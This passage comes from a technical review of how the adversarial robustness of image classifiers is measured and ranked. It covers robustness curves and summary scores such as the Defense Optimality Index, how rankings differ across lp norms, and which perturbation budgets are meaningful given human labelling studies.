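| 25 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The correction moves the limit at which B overtakes A from 13.75 to about 9.5. Dividing by clean accuracy has the same effect as excluding the images each model already gets wrong, and the same drawbacks for ranking models. Kunhardt and colleagues wanted to compare datasets instead. Their networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 80 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the question was which group lost accuracy faster relative to where it started. They warn that the comparison would mislead if the datasets had different numbers of classes, because a two-class model can get 50 per cent by guessing and a ten-class model only 10.

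They compared 20 networks of each of three architectures per dataset and found that those trained on MNIST were more robust than those trained on CIFAR-10. They used budgets from 0 to 0.3 because undefended networks rarely withstand perturbations of 0.3. That range is very wide for CIFAR-10, where a common budget, 8/255, is only about a tenth of it. The attack was FGSM, and accuracy rose again at large budgets on some of the CIFAR-10 curves, which cannot happen with a perfect attack. The direction of the result is plausible, but the values of R measure resistance to FGSM over that range, not worst-case robustness.

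The Accuracy-Robustness Area, from *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019), has no upper limit on the budget. It is the area between a model's curve and that of a naive classifier, which removes the credit for guessing. If accuracy falls in a straight line, the area is roughly

½ · S · (A − N)

where A is clean accuracy, N is the naive classifier's accuracy, and S is the budget at which the model has no predictive power left. One network in the paper has A = 0.684, N = 0.1 and S ≈ 0.07, which gives 0.0204, close to the measured 0.0197. A network with 94 per cent clean accuracy that loses its predictive power at about 0.049 would have the same area. The two straight lines would cross at about 0.029, and the shared score would not reveal it.

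Another option is to average robust accuracy over several budgets, as Ding and colleagues did when evaluating MMA training. This average approximates the area under the curve, and it depends on which budgets are included, just as the area depends on its upper limit. Over budgets of 0, 4, 8 and 12, model A averages 55 per cent and model B 52.5 per cent. Adding a budget of 16 changes the averages to 44 and 46 per cent, putting B ahead.

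A cut-off creates worse problems when only the distances below it are averaged, as in the adversarial severity of Bastani and colleagues. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues object in *Robustness Margin* that this again requires an expert to choose the budget. The average can also fall when a model becomes more robust. Excluding the image that model A already gets wrong, its distances below 8 are 4, 5, 6 and 7, with a mean of 5.5. If the distance of 7 rose to 9, it would drop out of the average, and the mean would fall to 5.

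*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) uses the model's confidence as well as its final label. For each image, the method searches for small changes that lower the model's confidence as far as possible. The best trade-offs between size and confidence form a frontier, which the paper summarises as an "adversarial hypervolume". This can distinguish an image on which confidence falls gradually from one on which it drops sharply only near the boundary, even if both have the same minimal distance. But confidence depends on the scale of a network's scores. Doubling every score leaves all the labels, and therefore the robustness curve, unchanged, but usually makes the network appear more confident. A measure based on confidence has to correct for this before it can be used to compare models.

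### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues (2026) propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) as a ranking that does not depend on a reference budget. It compares each model with an imaginary one that is as robust on every image as the best real model in the pool:

d*(x) = largest d(x; g) over all models g in the pool

The robustness curve of these distances is the defence frontier. Let ε* be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The index of model f is

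DOI(f) = (area under f's curve from 0 to ε*) ÷ (area under the frontier from 0 to ε*)

A model scores 1 only if its curve matches the frontier at every budget.

The formula reduces to something simpler. No model's distance on any image exceeds d*(x), and no d*(x) exceeds ε*, so every model's curve has reached zero by ε*. The area up to ε* is then the whole area under the curve, which equals the mean distance:

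DOI(f) = (mean of d(x; f)) ÷ (mean of d*(x))

The denominator is the same for every model. Ranking by DOI is therefore exactly the same as ranking by mean measured distance.

The index is a mean, which gives equal weight to every unit of distance, so raising an image's distance from 24 to 25 counts as much as raising one from 7 to 8. This weighting is a choice about which budgets matter, even though nobody has to pick a budget to compute the index. Model B scores higher than model A on the index, in the ratio 9 to 7, although A is ahead at every budget below 9.

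The CIFAR-10 results in ℓ2 include a similar case. Model C4 leads C8 by 70.1 to 62.2 per cent at the reference budget of 0.5, but C8 has the higher index, 73.9 per cent to 58.3, so its mean distance is about 27 per cent larger. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area does not show whether a model is stronger against small or large perturbations, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their application.

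The pool of models affects the scores but not the order of the models already in it. Suppose the pool contains only models A and B. If the same images are hard for both, the mean of d* is 10.6 and their scores are 66 and 85 per cent. If the images that are hardest for one are easiest for the other, the mean of d* is 13 and the scores are 54 and 69 per cent. Adding a third model can only raise the frontier, which lowers both scores by the same factor. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed pool so that new models can be scored against a common frontier. This keeps the scores comparable, but a ranking needs only each model's mean distance under the same attacks on the same images.

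The gap between a model's score and 100 per cent contains information that its mean distance lacks. C6 has the highest ℓ∞ score on CIFAR-10, 87.7 per cent, so the frontier's mean distance is 14 per cent larger than C6's. Other models must be more robust than C6 on many individual images, or at least appear to be. The frontier takes the largest of 20 measured distances for each image, and each of these is an upper bound on the true distance, so it tends to select the distances that the attacks overestimated most.

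The ℓ0 results show how attack errors affect the scores. When the attack ensemble grew from 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image, C9's index rose from 60.8 to 64.6 per cent. A stronger attack cannot have made C9 more robust, so the frontier's area must have shrunk by at least 6 per cent. This happened because the extra queries found errors at smaller distances on other models, including C15, whose index fell from 60.3 to 56.8 per cent, moving it from just above C8 to well below it. Such changes in order were rare, and six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset kept the same ranking for all three ensemble sizes.

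### Fitting a distribution

If the distances followed a known type of distribution, two or three numbers could reproduce the whole curve. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, tested the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a normal distribution. With μ and s for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, the curve would be

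ρ(ε) = ρ(0) · [1 − Φ((ln ε − μ) ÷ s)]

One study tested 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks on the first 100 test images, excluding any that the network being tested misclassified. It used a verifier, a program that can prove that no error exists within a given ℓ∞ budget, instead of attacks. For each image, a search over 200 budgets from 0.001 to 0.399 found the largest one that the verifier could prove safe. The study compared these budgets with a log-normal distribution using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. The test did not reject the log-normal for 11 of the 12 networks.

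Failure to reject a distribution is weak support for it. With 100 images, the standard test rejects a distribution at the 5 per cent level only if the gap between the distribution and the data reaches about 14 percentage points. The test also assumes that the distribution was fixed in advance, so estimating μ and s from the same images makes rejection even less likely.

The example of models A and B shows that a fit can pass the standard test and still rank two models in the wrong order. If we fit a log-normal to each model's non-zero distances and multiply by clean accuracy, then at a budget of 8 we get a robust accuracy of 37 per cent for model A and 44 per cent for model B. The true figures are 50 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. The fit fails on model A because half of A's distances lie between 9 and 11, whereas a log-normal has a long tail to the right. The test would reject neither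 fit because there are so few images.

The smallest distances are a particular concern because gaps in the tail of a distribution are too small for this test to detect. For one of the 12 networks, relu_9_200, the distances on 95 training images have a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. In a log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, fewer than one image in a million would have a distance below 0.005, but the smallest distance in the sample was 0.003. A different fitting method would give a wider distribution, and the verifier may have run out of time and understated that one distance, but the fit still needs checking at small budgets.

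The log-normal fitted less well on networks trained to be robust, which are the ones that robustness benchmarks rank. Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the MNIST networks with FGSM and PGD, and the test rejected the log-normal for all four on test images. But for one traffic-sign architecture, the test rejected the log-normal after standard training and not after either kind of adversarial training. Larger networks gave little usable evidence. The test did not reject the log-normal for one convolutional MNIST network, but the verifier had left gaps in the search for 98 per cent of its images.

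Even a log-normal that fits well would restrict the shapes that curves can take. With each model's errors excluded, two log-normal curves cross exactly once if their values of s differ, and never if only their medians differ. They therefore cannot reproduce the curves of PGD-AT and TRADES, which cross twice. The log-normal may adequately summarize the middle of the curve for conventionally trained MNIST networks, but the evidence does not support using it to replace the measured distances of robust models.

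### A few percentiles

Percentiles summarise the distances without assuming a shape for their distribution. Kielhöfer and colleagues propose a single low percentile, which they call the robustness margin. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, such as 5 per cent, and the margin is the largest budget at which at most that share of correctly classified images fails. They argue that practitioners are more used to setting an acceptable failure rate than a perturbation size.

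This measure has to leave out misclassified images, because otherwise the 5th percentile would be zero for every model whose clean accuracy is below 95 per cent. The margin therefore has to be reported alongside clean accuracy.

Estimating a low percentile also requires a fairly large sample. With 20 images, there is a 36 per cent chance that none falls below the true 5th percentile, and bringing that chance under 5 per cent takes 59 images. In their experiments, a method that assumed nothing about the distribution needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably. A method that assumed a log-normal distribution needed about 100, but it relies on the log-normal fitting well in the lower tail.

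Two of the MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues tested show why one percentile is not enough. At a budget of 0.012, the network labelled "net" is robust on 100 per cent of the training images it classifies correctly, and relu_4_1024 is robust on 93 per cent of its own. At 0.04, net falls to 49 per cent and relu_4_1024 to 66 per cent. The 5th percentile would therefore rank net first, while the median ranks relu_4_1024 first. The mean also ranks relu_4_1024 first, at 0.073 compared with 0.042 for net.

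Reporting several percentiles preserves this kind of reversal. For models A and B, with all ten images included, three percentiles are enough:

| Percentile of the distances | Robust accuracy at that distance | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 80% | 4.5 | 0 |
| 50th | 50% | 8 | 6 |
| 80th | 20% | 9.5 | 18 |

Model A is ahead at the 20th and 50th percentiles and model B at the 80th, so the curves must cross. The table shows that they cross between budgets of 8 and 9.5, and the true crossing is at 9. At 8, A's robust accuracy is 50 per cent, and B's is at most that because its median is only 6. At 9.5, A's robust accuracy is down to 20 per cent, and B's is at least that because its 80th percentile is 18.

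Percentiles are also less sensitive than the mean to failed attacks. If the attack had returned 125 instead of 25 for model B's most robust image, none of the figures in the table would change. But two crossings between the same neighbouring percentiles can still go undetected, because the second restores the original order before the next percentile.

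## Does a curve in one norm tell us about another?

Each robustness curve measures distances in a single norm. If we ignore the limits on valid pixel values, a linear classifier's curve in one norm determines its curves in the others, so testers would need only one set of attacks. Even so, linear classifiers can rank differently in different norms, and trained networks often do.

### The distance to a straight boundary

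A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and answers according to the sign of the score, w · x + b. A change δ moves the score by w · δ, so an attacker has to find a δ that cancels the score. Hölder's inequality limits how far a change of a given size can move it:

|w · δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ · ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm with index q is called the dual of the norm with index p. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The change must therefore have a size of at least |w · x + b| ÷ ‖w‖_q. Some change always achieves this minimum, so for a correctly classified input

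dₚ(x) = |w · x + b| ÷ ‖w‖_q

Suppose that the weights are (3, 4) and the score is 10.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Distance | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 10 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.43 | (−1.43, −1.43) |

Under ℓ1, the attacker does best by changing only the input value with the largest weight. Under ℓ∞, changing a second value as much as the first does not make the perturbation any larger, so the attacker changes both.

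The ratios between these distances don't depend on the score, so every correctly classified input is 1.25 times as far from the boundary in ℓ1 as in ℓ2, and 0.71 times as far in ℓ∞. The classifier's ℓ1 curve is therefore its ℓ2 curve scaled by 1.25 along the budget axis, and its ℓ∞ curve is the ℓ2 curve scaled by 0.71. Göpfert and colleagues proved this for the three norms, and Risse and colleagues extended it to every ℓp norm with p from 1 to infinity.

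The theorem doesn't account for the limits on pixel values. An attacker can't lower a pixel by 2.5 if pixels run from 0 to 1, so on real images the ratios can vary even for a linear classifier. The theorem also doesn't cover ℓ0. Without limits on pixel values, changing one pixel with a non-zero weight is always enough to change a linear classifier's prediction, so every correctly classified image has an ℓ0 distance of 1.

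### Two linear classifiers stretch differently

The stretching factors depend on the weights, so a comparison in one norm need not hold in another. Risse and colleagues draw two linear classifiers whose curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. The same effect occurs in a small numerical example. Classifier V has weights (1, 0) and a vertical boundary, and classifier D has weights (1, 1) and a diagonal boundary. Both have b = 0. The data are two positive points, (4, 3) and (10, 2), and two negative points, (−4, −3) and (−10, −2). Both classifiers label all four correctly, and each distance below applies to one positive and one negative point.

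| Norm | Distances for V | Distances for D | Ahead where the curves differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 and 10 | 7 and 12 | D |
| ℓ2 | 4 and 10 | 4.95 and 8.49 | D at budgets from 4 to 4.95, V from 8.49 to 10 |
| ℓ∞ | 4 and 10 | 3.5 and 6 | V |

V is at least as robust as D at every perturbation budget in ℓ∞, while D is at least as robust as V at every budget in ℓ1. In ℓ2, which one is more robust depends on the budget. V uses only one input value, so the distances to its decision boundary are the same in every norm. D spreads its weight over two values, which an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit by changing both at once.

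Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) apply the same principle to training in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. They use an earlier result that training a linear classifier against worst-case changes bounded in one norm amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. Defending against ℓ1 attacks therefore means penalizing the largest weight, which tends to spread the weights evenly.

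They tested this on spam filters and on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker wants to alter as few words or keywords as possible. The classifier with the penalty on its largest weight lost performance most slowly as the number of changes grew. On an image of a handwritten 9, it was safer than a standard support vector machine against an ℓ1 attack, while the standard machine was safer against an ℓ2 attack. One digit is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the distance formula. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) similarly reports that, in linear models, having many zero weights helps against ℓ∞ attacks but has no clear connection with robustness in ℓ2.

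### Curved boundaries

With a curved boundary, even one classifier's curves can have different shapes in different norms. Göpfert and colleagues use a classifier of points in the plane whose boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁². They choose test points that all lie at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from the parabola. Three points that fit this recipe are enough to show what happens:

| Point | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
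|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.89, 0.55) | 1.15 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (1.21, −0.46) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |

In ℓ2, robust accuracy falls from 100 per cent to zero in one step at a budget of 1. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, it falls in three steps. The decision boundary is a parabola, so its angle relative to each point differs, and the ratios between the point's ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to the boundary differ too. With a straight boundary, those ratios would be the same for every point. Rescaling the single step in ℓ2 therefore can't produce the three steps in ℓ∞.

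Curvature does not always have this effect. Göpfert and colleagues also give a set of points for which the same parabola has nearly identical robustness curves in all three norms.

### What the inequalities between norms guarantee

Some relations hold for every classifier. The ℓ∞ size of a change is never larger than its ℓ2 size, which is never larger than its ℓ1 size. The minimal distances follow the same order, and so do the curves:

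ρ∞(ε) ≤ ρ₂(ε) ≤ ρ₁(ε)

Göpfert and colleagues conclude that showing robustness in ℓ∞ is enough to show it in any of these other norms. This is correct if the budget is the same number in each norm, but the usual budgets differ widely. Robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, or about 0.031, guarantees robustness to ℓ2 changes of the same size, which is about a sixteenth of the CIFAR-10 reference budget of 0.5. The guarantee in ℓ1 is also about 0.031, while the reference budget is 12.

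Guarantees in the other direction are just as weak. Shifting every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 changes the image by about 1.7 in ℓ2, so ℓ2 robustness guarantees robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞ only if it extends to about three and a half times the ℓ2 reference budget. The inequalities therefore can't show whether a model that is robust at one reference budget is robust at another. They also compare only the curves of a single model, so they can't show which of two models is more robust.

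Guarantees in two norms together imply more. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, consider a model that withstands every change within 12 in ℓ1 and every change within 8/255 in ℓ∞. A change that breaks it must exceed both limits, and any such change has an ℓ2 size of at least about 0.22. For a linear classifier the guarantee is much stronger. The squared ℓ2 norm of the weights is at most the product of their ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, so the distance formula gives

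d₂(x)² ≥ d₁(x) · d∞(x)

With weights (3, 4) and a score of 10, the squared ℓ2 distance is 4, and this bound requires it to be at least 3.57. With an ℓ1 distance of 12 and an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, the ℓ2 distance must be at least 0.61, which is above the reference budget. Croce and Hein's exact formula gives almost the same value, although they print 0.6178. Both guarantees come from their earlier paper, *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019).

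Neural networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein tested whether the stronger figure is a useful guide. They trained versions of one ResNet-18 with different pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets that had the same product. The general guarantee ranged from 0.13 to 0.44 across the pairs, but the ℓ2 curves were similar, as expected from the linear formula. This supports using the formula as a rule of thumb, but it does not guarantee robustness on any particular image, and the curves come from a single attack.

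### Trained models

Risse and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 networks whose robustness ranking differs between an ℓ∞ test and an ℓ2 test. One was trained using MMR + AT with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, and the other using MMR-UNIV, which is meant to give robustness in every norm. The first is more robust at 2/255 in ℓ∞, but the second is more robust at 0.1 in ℓ2, even though the first was trained with that budget.

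The change of norm may not be the whole explanation. At a much smaller ℓ2 budget of 3/255, or about 0.012, the first network is also ahead, so the two ℓ2 curves cross below 0.1. Risse and colleagues describe the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 plots as similar overall and warn that comparing networks at one budget per norm can hide this similarity.

Croce and Hein isolate the effect of the norm better by training the same architecture, a ResNet-18, separately against attacks in each norm. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the reference budgets, averaged over three runs.

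| Training norm | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% |
| ℓ1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% |

Each network is most robust in the norm it was trained on. Robustness carries over fairly well from ℓ1 or ℓ∞ training to ℓ2, but poorly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, whose attacks are least alike. The ℓ∞ network leads the ℓ1 network by 26 points in one test and trails it by 53 in another.

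*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that, in general, no single decision boundary is optimally robust in all norms. For two classes on concentric spheres, the most robust boundary in ℓ2 is a third sphere halfway between them, but the most robust boundary in ℓ∞ has a different shape.

A model's rank can change greatly from one norm to another. Scionis and colleagues (2026) rank models in each norm by the Defense Optimality Index, which gives the same order as the mean distance. On CIFAR-10, C6 is first of 20 in ℓ∞ and 16th in ℓ2, while C8 is first in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ∞. At the reference budgets, C6 has a robust accuracy of 66.7 per cent in ℓ∞ and 7.8 per cent in ℓ1, while C8 has 35.7 per cent in ℓ∞ and 51.7 per cent in ℓ1.

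The next table gives rank correlations calculated from the published rankings.

| Norms compared | CIFAR-10, 20 models | ImageNet, 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| ℓ0 and ℓ∞ | −0.36 | 0.87 |

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 rankings nearly agree, but the ℓ∞ ranking has almost no correlation with either. Even these near-zero correlations are raised by three models that rank at the bottom in all three norms. Without those models, the correlation with the ℓ∞ ranking falls to −0.55 for ℓ2 and −0.65 for ℓ1.

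The norms used in training explain most of this. The top 11 models in ℓ∞ were all trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the top six in ℓ1 are the models trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 or a combination of norms. The exact ranks matter less than this division. C6 ranks 16th in ℓ2, for example, but its mean distance is only 9 per cent below that of the model in eighth place.

The ImageNet rankings agree much better across norms, and all ten of those models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks. I4, I9 and I10 are among the top four in every norm. A model can therefore do well in several norms, relative to the others in this pool, without being trained against attacks in each one. But these three models come from a single research project, so they are weaker evidence than three independent models would be.

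Even models trained against attacks in the same norm can be similarly robust in that norm but differ widely in another. Croce and Hein tested two ImageNet models that an earlier group had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called DeiT-S. At 4/255 in ℓ∞, the ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of 36.7 per cent and DeiT-S has 35.6 per cent. At a budget of 2 in ℓ2, the figures are 15.6 and 40.1 per cent. The ℓ∞ results don't reveal this gap of more than 24 points, so anyone who cares about ℓ2 attacks has to measure the ℓ2 curve.

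### What separate curves leave out

A set of curves, one for each norm, shows which kinds of change a model withstands and at what sizes, but not the share of images on which it withstands all of them. Calculating this share, called union accuracy, requires the results for each image. Croce and Hein's ℓ2-trained network correctly classifies 27.3 per cent of images under ℓ∞ attack, 68.7 per cent under ℓ2 and 25.3 per cent under ℓ1. From these figures alone, union accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 25.3 per cent, and the measured value is 20.9 per cent.

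*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports this joint figure directly. Its method, which routes each input among several specialised subnetworks, reaches a union accuracy of 18.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The better of the two methods it is compared with reaches 15.9 per cent. Robust CurveMoE's accuracy against ℓ1 attacks alone is 28.4 per cent, so at least a third of the images that survive ℓ1 attacks fail under an attack in another norm.

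*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that worst-case accuracy across norms was on average 23.5 points below accuracy in ℓ∞. Models trained for ℓ∞ were consistently weakest in ℓ1. Any such gap depends on the budget chosen for each norm, and a smaller ℓ1 budget would narrow this one. If the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets were equal, accuracy in ℓ1 would be at least as high as in ℓ∞, so ℓ1 could not be the weak point.

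Other changes preserve an image's meaning but are large in these norms. Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel inverts every pixel. This change has ℓ∞ size 1, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, yet the picture looks the same. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) makes this point about rotations and translations in general, and shows that an attacker can also combine them with a small ℓ∞ change.

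Making a model robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for a simple two-class task. A model can resist ℓ∞ changes by relying on one highly informative pixel, but an attacker who can shift the image by up to three pixels in each direction can move that pixel to any of 49 positions and hide it among the other pixels.

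Patches, which replace a small region of the image, give another ranking. Croce and Hein tested larger CIFAR-10 networks, WideResNet-28-10s, against eight kinds of attack absent from their training. Against patches, the ℓ1-trained network kept 41.3 per cent accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one 21.6 per cent. Against frames, which alter only the border of the image, the ℓ∞-trained network did better, with 26.2 per cent accuracy to the ℓ1-trained network's 21.1 per cent. Against artificial fog, a network with no adversarial training kept 47.3 per cent accuracy, more than the networks trained in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

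Training in several norms helped to a limited extent. The network trained against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks withstood all eight attacks on 15.9 per cent of images, compared with 2.0 per cent for the network trained against ℓ∞ alone. Scionis and colleagues leave patches and semantic changes out of their attack pool but note that their method could include them, since it needs only a distance for each image. Those distances would need their own scales, such as degrees for a rotation or area for a patch.

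## Which perturbation sizes should count?

When the robustness curves of two models cross, the ranking depends on which perturbation budgets count. Supporters of a single budget can argue that the threat model already specifies it, but supporters of whole curves can reply that nobody knows an attacker's limit well enough to rank models at a single value. Both sides need an upper limit, because a large enough change turns the image into a picture of something else, and a good classifier should then change its answer.

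### The case for one stated budget

Carlini and colleagues argue that a robustness claim is testable only if the attacker's limits are specified, and that errors outside those limits do not refute it. Fixing the budget in advance also stops a developer from choosing the point on the curve where the model looks best.

This argument requires every claim to name a budget, but a developer can make several claims. Publishing a curve means making one at each budget, and an attack can refute any of them. Carlini and colleagues themselves list the mean or median minimal distance as a common definition of robustness, alongside the worst-case loss at a given budget. Choosing a single reference budget adds a judgement about which failures matter.

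The reason for measuring robustness affects how easy it is to decide which perturbation sizes should count. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons: to stop a real attacker, to test a system's worst-case behaviour, and to measure progress towards human-level abilities. Only the first involves an attacker whose limits an evaluator could investigate, and those limits may have little to do with the size of the change. For example, someone writing malware can change as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its damage. For someone measuring progress towards human vision, the natural limit is the point where people stop recognising the image.

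The usual defence of small budgets is that small changes do not alter the correct label. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objects that this reasoning supports other values just as well as the customary ones. If every change up to 8/255 preserves the label, so does every change up to 4/255. Label preservation can justify an upper limit on the budgets that count, but not ranking models only at that limit.

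### How far apart the classes are

To find the upper limit, Risse and colleagues took samples of several datasets and measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. The table gives the smallest such ℓ∞ distance on a scale from 0 to 1, and half that distance in units of 1/255.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 112/255 |
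| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 46/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34/255 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 9/255 |

They conclude that on CIFAR-10 an attacker can turn images of different classes into each other from a budget of about 0.25, and that any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness from there on. But the conflict starts at half the distance between two images of different classes. If they are D apart, the image halfway between them is D/2 from each, so an attacker with a budget of D/2 can turn either one into it. The classifier gives this halfway image a single label, so it fails on at least one of the two originals. Perfect robustness becomes impossible at about 34/255 on the CIFAR-10 sample and at about 9/255 on the traffic signs, which is barely above the reference budget for CIFAR-10.

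Perfect robustness is possible in principle for perturbations smaller than half the smallest distance between classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves this for classes that are at least 2r apart. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class stays correct under any change smaller than r, because the changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

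Yang and colleagues measured distances over the full training sets and found smaller minima, 0.212 for CIFAR-10 and 0.737 for MNIST. Half of each minimum is about 27/255 for CIFAR-10 and 94/255 for MNIST. Adding images to a sample can only lower the minimum, and a single bad image can make it misleadingly small. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Yang and colleagues got a minimum of 0.094 after removing three of the 73,257 images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels.

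A single conflicting pair also forces only one error among thousands of images. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) show in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* how to calculate the minimum number of errors for two classes. At budget ε, they link every pair of images from different classes that are at most 2ε apart. A classifier must fail on at least one image in each linked pair, so k pairs with no image in common mean at least k errors. The largest possible k is exactly the minimum number of errors. With 2,000 images in each class and 400 such pairs, no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 90 per cent. Repeating the calculation at each budget gives a ceiling for the whole robustness curve.

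With more than two classes, three or more images can conflict at once. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the calculation to this case on MNIST. Counting three-way conflicts as well as pairs lowers the ceiling, but makes little difference at small budgets.

Trained networks fall far short of these ceilings. In ℓ2, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap grew with the budget and was especially large on CIFAR-10. In ℓ∞, the two classes they tested were so far apart that the ceiling was of little interest. Distance between classes is also a poor measure of a dataset's difficulty. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports variants of MNIST with equal distances between classes but different robust accuracies.

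### Small changes that alter the label

Distances between images in a dataset overstate the safe range because they only measure how far an image is from the nearest example of another class in that dataset. An attacker can create new images, some of which are much closer.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, created such images from MNIST digits. Their program finds the image of a different digit that is closest to the original after small rotations and shifts, then uses it as a guide for altering the original within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled both altered and unaltered digits. The table shows how often at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label.

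| ℓ∞ budget | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A budget of 0.3 is less than half the smallest distance between MNIST classes in both sets of measurements, yet perturbations within that budget changed what people saw in at least a fifth of the digits.

Robustness at these budgets can be a defect. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87 per cent robust accuracy at 0.4. The network kept the original label on 96 per cent of the 100 digits that the program had altered by up to 0.4, but agreed with the human labellers only 63 per cent of the time. On the hand-altered digits it agreed with them 12 per cent of the time. The guarantee was sound, but under it an answer of "3" still counted as correct when the image had become a 5. Networks trained at larger ℓ∞ budgets also agreed with people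 less often on the altered digits. A model whose robustness curve stays high at such budgets may therefore be ignoring meaningful changes.

No single size separates harmless changes from meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 size 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the bird easily recognisable. They also prove that a distance measure that always rates label-preserving changes as smaller than label-changing ones is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

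Estimates for CIFAR-10 suggest that perturbations begin to change the class people see well below the 34/255 that pixel distances suggest. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treat changes of 8/255 as imperceptible. At 16/255, they find that some attacked images look unchanged and others partly resemble another class. At 32/255, many have changed class, and they consider robustness there to have no practical relevance. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses similar limits for an area score, 16/255 where changes become visible and 30/255 where people no longer recognise the class. Tramèr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers.

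Addepalli and colleagues also show that raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the clean accuracy of a network with standard adversarial training from 81.1 to 64.9 per cent. They attribute such losses to training images that partly look like a deer but carry the label "frog". Larger training budgets tend to lower clean accuracy anyway, so this explanation probably accounts for only part of the drop.

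Even at 8/255, an attack can change some images so much that people mislabel them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 73.7 per cent at 8/255, the best result at the time. AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label those images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. On 39 per cent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the CIFAR-10 model.

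If people would correctly label every attacked image that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90 per cent. The team's projection of robust accuracy also levels off near 90 per cent as computation increases. The match is suggestive, but the human figure comes from three people, all involved in the research. They correctly labelled about 64 per cent of the attacked versions of the 2,629 images, and the paper reports that the attack caused a drop of 25 per cent, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. Some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise even before the attack.

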